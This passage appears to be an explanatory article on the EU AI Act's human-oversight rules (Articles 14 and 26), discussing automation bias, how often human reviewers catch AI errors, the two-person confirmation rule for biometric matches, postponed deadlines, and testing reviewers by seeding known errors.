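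The European Commission's *Article 14*, the Act's oversight rule as amended to July 2026, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, detect malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and overrule or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

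These requirements match the two parts of the detection rate. Awareness of automation bias may lead people to examine more answers, and competence helps them recognize more of the errors in those answers. But neither article sets a minimum detection rate or requires anyone to measure it. A bank could appoint a trained employee to review an AI's loan decisions and give her the power to reverse them, without ever learning what share of the wrong decisions she catches. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute in Germany, warns in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying once a person is reviewing the results.

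The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Two people who each independently catch 50 percent of the false matches will together catch 75 percent, but if each catches only 15 percent, together they catch about 28 percent. The gain is smaller if the second person looks less closely because they know the first has approved the match.

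According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, lawmakers postponed the high-risk obligations from August 2026 to December 2027 for one group of systems and to August 2028 for another, so organizations have some time to prepare. Employers will probably judge reviewers' competence partly by diplomas, and some of the reviewers they appoint will have studied with a chatbot. But ordinary exams rarely test whether a student would notice a mistake that nobody had warned her about. An employer could test this by mixing known errors into a reviewer's ordinary work and counting how many she catches.
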